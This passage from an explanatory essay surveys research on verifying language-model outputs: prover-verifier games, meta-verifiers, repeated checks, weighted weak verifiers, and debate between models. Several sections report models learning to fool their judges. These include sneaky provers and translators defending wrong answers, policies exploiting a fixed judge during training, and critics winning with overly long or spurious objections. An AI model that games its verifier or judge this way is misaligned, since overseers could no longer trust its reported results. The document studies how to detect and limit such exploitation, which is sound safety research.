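The researchers also wanted people to be able to check the solutions. In their main study, 75 people judged solutions in at most 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper, and gave nearly 16,000 verdicts. Training the prover only to reach correct answers made its solutions longer and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. With the game, people's accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions improved from round to round. By the end, it matched their accuracy on the original model's solutions, although the trained prover solved many more problems.

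People also seemed to find the sneaky prover's later errors harder to spot, but this comes from a pilot study with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

Making solutions easier to check lowered the prover's accuracy, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee try to avoid this loss by splitting the prover into a solver and a translator. The solver trains only to be correct and then stays fixed. The translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer, and is shown the correct one so that it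 can avoid it.

| Model | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. The comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the benefit, because the prover in that game had no room to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have lowered its score. They also ran no study with people. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to present a wrong answer, and the accuracy figures don't show how many of these answers the verifier accepts. The sneaky translator adapted to the verifier and needed longer to fool it in the second round, but two rounds with small, old models provide only preliminary evidence.

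Both versions need an answer key for training. Kirchner and colleagues also found that the game failed when the verifier was as large as the prover, perhaps because the prover could then predict the verifier's mistakes more easily. They also found that training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover.

### Checking whether the criticisms are real

A generative verifier can give the right score for a bad reason. For example, it may invent a flaw in a proof that has a different, real one, and a reward based only on the score would not penalize this. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) added a check for this in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their verifier lists the problems in a proof and then scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. A meta-verifier, trained on experts' ratings of such lists, judges whether the problems exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward is its scoring accuracy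 multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so both must be high for the verifier to earn a high reward.

The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. But the meta-verifier supplied both those ratings and part of the reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not they are better.

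The researchers then trained a generator to write a proof and assess it. Leaving out a formatting requirement, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,m\,(1 - |s' - s|)$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $m$ is the rating of its self-assessment. If the proof is wrong and the verifier notices, so that $s = 0$, admitting the error earns up to 0.24 and claiming success earns nothing. But if the verifier misses the error and $s = 1$, claiming success earns up to 1 and admitting a fatal error earns 0.76. The reward therefore encourages honesty only about errors that the verifier catches.

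To keep up with the generator, Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier on the generator's new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported problem. A proof with enough confirmed problems received the lowest score from its analyses, and a proof with none received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. However, if every analysis misses an error, the proof gets a 1, and the verifier learns to accept that kind of error.

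The meta-verifier is one of the few remedies that a generator adapted to during development. For the hardest problems, the final model kept revising a pool of proofs until one passed 64 checks or the model reached a limit. Experts graded the results, and the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Because the grades didn't come from the system's own verifier, they show that the whole system worked on competition problems, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

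### Why repeated checks reach a ceiling

Passing 64 checks sounds conclusive, and it would be if the checks were independent. Let $\beta$ be the verifier's true positive rate and $\alpha$ its false positive rate. A correct answer passes $k$ independent checks with probability $\beta^k$ and a wrong one with probability $\alpha^k$, so

$$\text{odds after } k \text{ passes} = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^k$$

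where $p$ is the share of answers that are correct. Each pass multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a few checks can make a mediocre verifier very reliable.

The formula assumes that every wrong answer is equally easy to catch. Han lets $\alpha$ vary from one wrong answer to the next. The share of wrong answers that survive $k$ checks is then the average of $\alpha^k$, which is larger than the $k$th power of the average. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer,

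$$\text{odds after } k \text{ passes} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1}{E[\alpha^k]}$$

The table shows the precision among answers that pass every check, starting from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers and a verifier that accepts 30% of the wrong ones on its first check. The middle column is Han's example, in which some errors are easier to catch than others but the verifier has some chance of catching each one. In the last column, the verifier never catches 10 of the 100 errors and accepts each of the others 22% of the time.

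| Checks passed | All errors equally easy to catch | Errors vary | 10 errors never caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 90.1% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 98.2% | 90.9% |

The columns start out equal, so measuring a single check can't tell them apart, but they diverge as the surviving errors get harder to catch. In the last column, the verifier accepts 30% of the errors it sees on the first check, 48% on the second and 76% on the third. If it can never catch a share $b$ of the errors, precision can't exceed

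$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,b}$$

however many checks the developer adds. Here that is 100/110, or 90.9%.

More checks can lower precision if the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers. A correct answer with an 80% chance of passing each check has a 1% chance of passing all twenty, while an error the verifier never catches always passes. In one of Han's examples, precision rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty.

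A developer who has reached the ceiling needs a different kind of check, such as running code, consulting a source or using another family of models. Changing the model family helps only partly, because judges from different companies share many errors. Han tested the theory only on simulated data with fixed error rates. A policy in training would probably lower the ceiling, because rewarding the errors the verifier misses increases their share.

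### Weighting many weak verifiers

Different verifiers can complement each other, but some should get much more weight than others. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined 33 open judges and scalar reward models into Weaver, the combined score that Iyengar tested. Choosing the weights with a large labelled dataset beat a simple average by up to 11 points, but most developers don't have that many labels.

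Weaver estimates the weights mainly from how often the verifiers agree. First it turns every score into an accept or reject and drops the least useful verifiers. If verifiers $i$ and $j$ err independently, they both accept an answer with probability

$$p \cdot \text{TPR}_i \cdot \text{TPR}_j + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}_i \cdot \text{FPR}_j$$

Measuring the left-hand side of this relation, how often both accept, requires no labels. The 33 verifiers form 528 pairs but have only 66 unknown rates, so Weaver can search for the rates that fit best. A small labelled sample, about 1% of the questions, supplies $p$. Weaver then scores each answer by Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by TPR/FPR for every acceptance and by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR) for every rejection.

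The researchers had Llama 3.3-70B write 100 answers to each question:

| Selection method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Average of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
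| Perfect selection | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

These large gains may not carry over to every setting. In Iyengar's test on GPQA questions, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score did worse than a single call to a model judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried grouping questions by the ratio of correct to wrong answers and fitting separate weights for each group. A developer without an answer key couldn't calculate that ratio, so any gain that depends on it would be hard to reproduce.

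The independence assumption is a bigger concern. If two verifiers both favor long answers, they agree more often than their accuracy justifies, which raises Weaver's estimates of their accuracy. Weaver also counts their shared preference twice. If one acceptance should triple the odds that an answer is correct and the two verifiers always agree, both acceptances together should still only triple the odds, but Weaver's formula multiplies them by nine. The researchers saw diminishing returns as they added verifiers, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions.

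Weaver kept improving as the number of answers grew, whereas the other methods soon levelled off. The researchers also trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's scores, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy while using a tiny fraction of the compute. But the generator stayed fixed throughout, so these results don't show whether Weaver or the smaller model would stay reliable as a reward in training.

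### Giving the judge an opposing argument

A supporting explanation makes most judges more willing to accept a wrong answer. In a debate, another model argues the opposite side and can point out a false claim or missing evidence. The judge then chooses between two arguments, which may be easier than finding the flaw alone.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Two copies of a model that could read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. For comparison, a single model, called a consultant, argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

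| Judge | No help | Consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. Judges were then right more often, because persuasion helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent. More persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent, made judges wrong more often. Whether persuasiveness is harmful therefore depends on whether someone equally persuasive argues for the other side.

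This selection was a mild form of adaptation to the judge, but the debaters didn't train against the judge. The verified quotations also matter a great deal because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could otherwise invent a story to support the wrong answer, and the judge couldn't tell.

Debate has worked less consistently when the judge can see the whole problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a stronger model propose an answer to a programming task or a visual puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree. They compared this with a consultant who defended the answer without opposition. The table shows the gain in macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 scores on correct and wrong answers, and how often the judge did its own checking in the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed:

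| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate | Own checking, consultant → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

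In the first three pairs, debate cut the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points, with little change in its rejection of correct answers. A simpler prompt halved the first pair's gain to 7.3 points. The gains in the last two pairs could be due to chance. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge often summarised the critic's argument instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before using debate, a developer can easily test whether the critic recognises correct answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's argument. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange and takes less compute. The generator did not adapt in these tests.

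A larger study with people also found mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose between two statements on unfamiliar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a consultant made no significant difference. The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief, so debate clearly corrected some of these, but 57.6% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

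Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Panels of model judges didn't improve significantly either. In panels of copies of one model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Discussion can therefore spread an error that wouldn't have spread if the judges had voted separately. The pattern reversed in more varied panels. None of these debaters trained against the judges.

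### Debate as a training method

The best evidence on adaptation comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which researchers at Google DeepMind trained one policy as both generator and critic on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the answers without an answer key and stayed fixed throughout training. It voted eight times on each answer. The generator's reward was the share $r$ of votes in its favour, and the critic's was $1-r$.

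Without a critic, the policy learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for many more steps. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. The stability matters more than the extra 2 points, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

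Some of the delay may reflect slower training, which could postpone exploitation without preventing it. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers used a quarter of the normal learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. But slower training wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

Adding a critic also gave the policy a second way to fool the judge. In early runs, the critic's arguments grew very long and it won on almost every problem, including those the generator had solved. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. The policy exploited an even weaker judge faster, but letting the generator reply to the critique made up for this. The same paper describes concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training raised accuracy while the critic learned to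 win with spurious objections. Debate can therefore reduce how much a generator exploits a judge, but only if someone also monitors the critic.

### What to measure before trusting a judge

The most important figure is the false positive rate on the generator's own errors. Errors made by another model or planted by researchers may be much easier to catch. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 5 points takes about 400 wrong answers, preferably to different questions. If the generator is right 92.5% of the time, finding that many wrong answers means collecting more than 5,000 answers.

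Running the judge twice on each wrong answer also shows how much repeated checks would help. If it accepts 30% of the errors on each run and the runs are independent, about 9% should pass both. If 14% do, some errors are consistently harder to catch than others. Han shows that two runs are enough to estimate this correlation, but estimating the largest share of errors that repeated checks could catch takes far more. In his simulations, five runs were barely enough to distinguish errors the judge never catches from those it catches 3% of the time, while fifty were enough.

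For best-of-n, the developer also needs to know how well the judge ranks answers to the same question. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by taking $n/2$ correct and $n/2$ wrong answers to each problem and checking whether the highest-scoring one was correct. Random selection gets 50% on this balanced test, and neither the generator's accuracy nor differences between questions can inflate the result. However, the test leaves out questions that the generator almost always gets right or wrong, so a developer should also test with the generator's natural mix of correct and wrong answers.

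Testing at larger $n$ doesn't require a new experiment for each value. The developer can draw one large pool of $N$ answers per question, label and score them, and rank them from the highest score down. If $y_i$ is 1 when the answer at rank $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and there are no ties, the expected accuracy of best-of-n is

$$\text{accuracy}(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{N-n+1} y_i \, \frac{\binom{N-i}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

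The fraction is the chance that a random sample of $n$ answers includes the one at rank $i$ and none ranked above it. With a pool of four answers in which only the top-ranked one is wrong, accuracy is 75% at $n = 1$, 50% at $n = 2$ and zero at $n = 4$. The pool has to be at least as large as the $n$ the developer plans to use. Plotting individual questions as well as the average shows where selection is failing.

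Training changes the generator, so a developer also needs to keep sampling the answers that the judge accepts, especially the highest-scoring ones, and have people or programs outside the training loop label them. If 10% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. If 1% are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of 299. These numbers assume that the checkers recognise every error they see, so people need enough time and access to the evidence, and programs should run tests that were not used to compute the reward.
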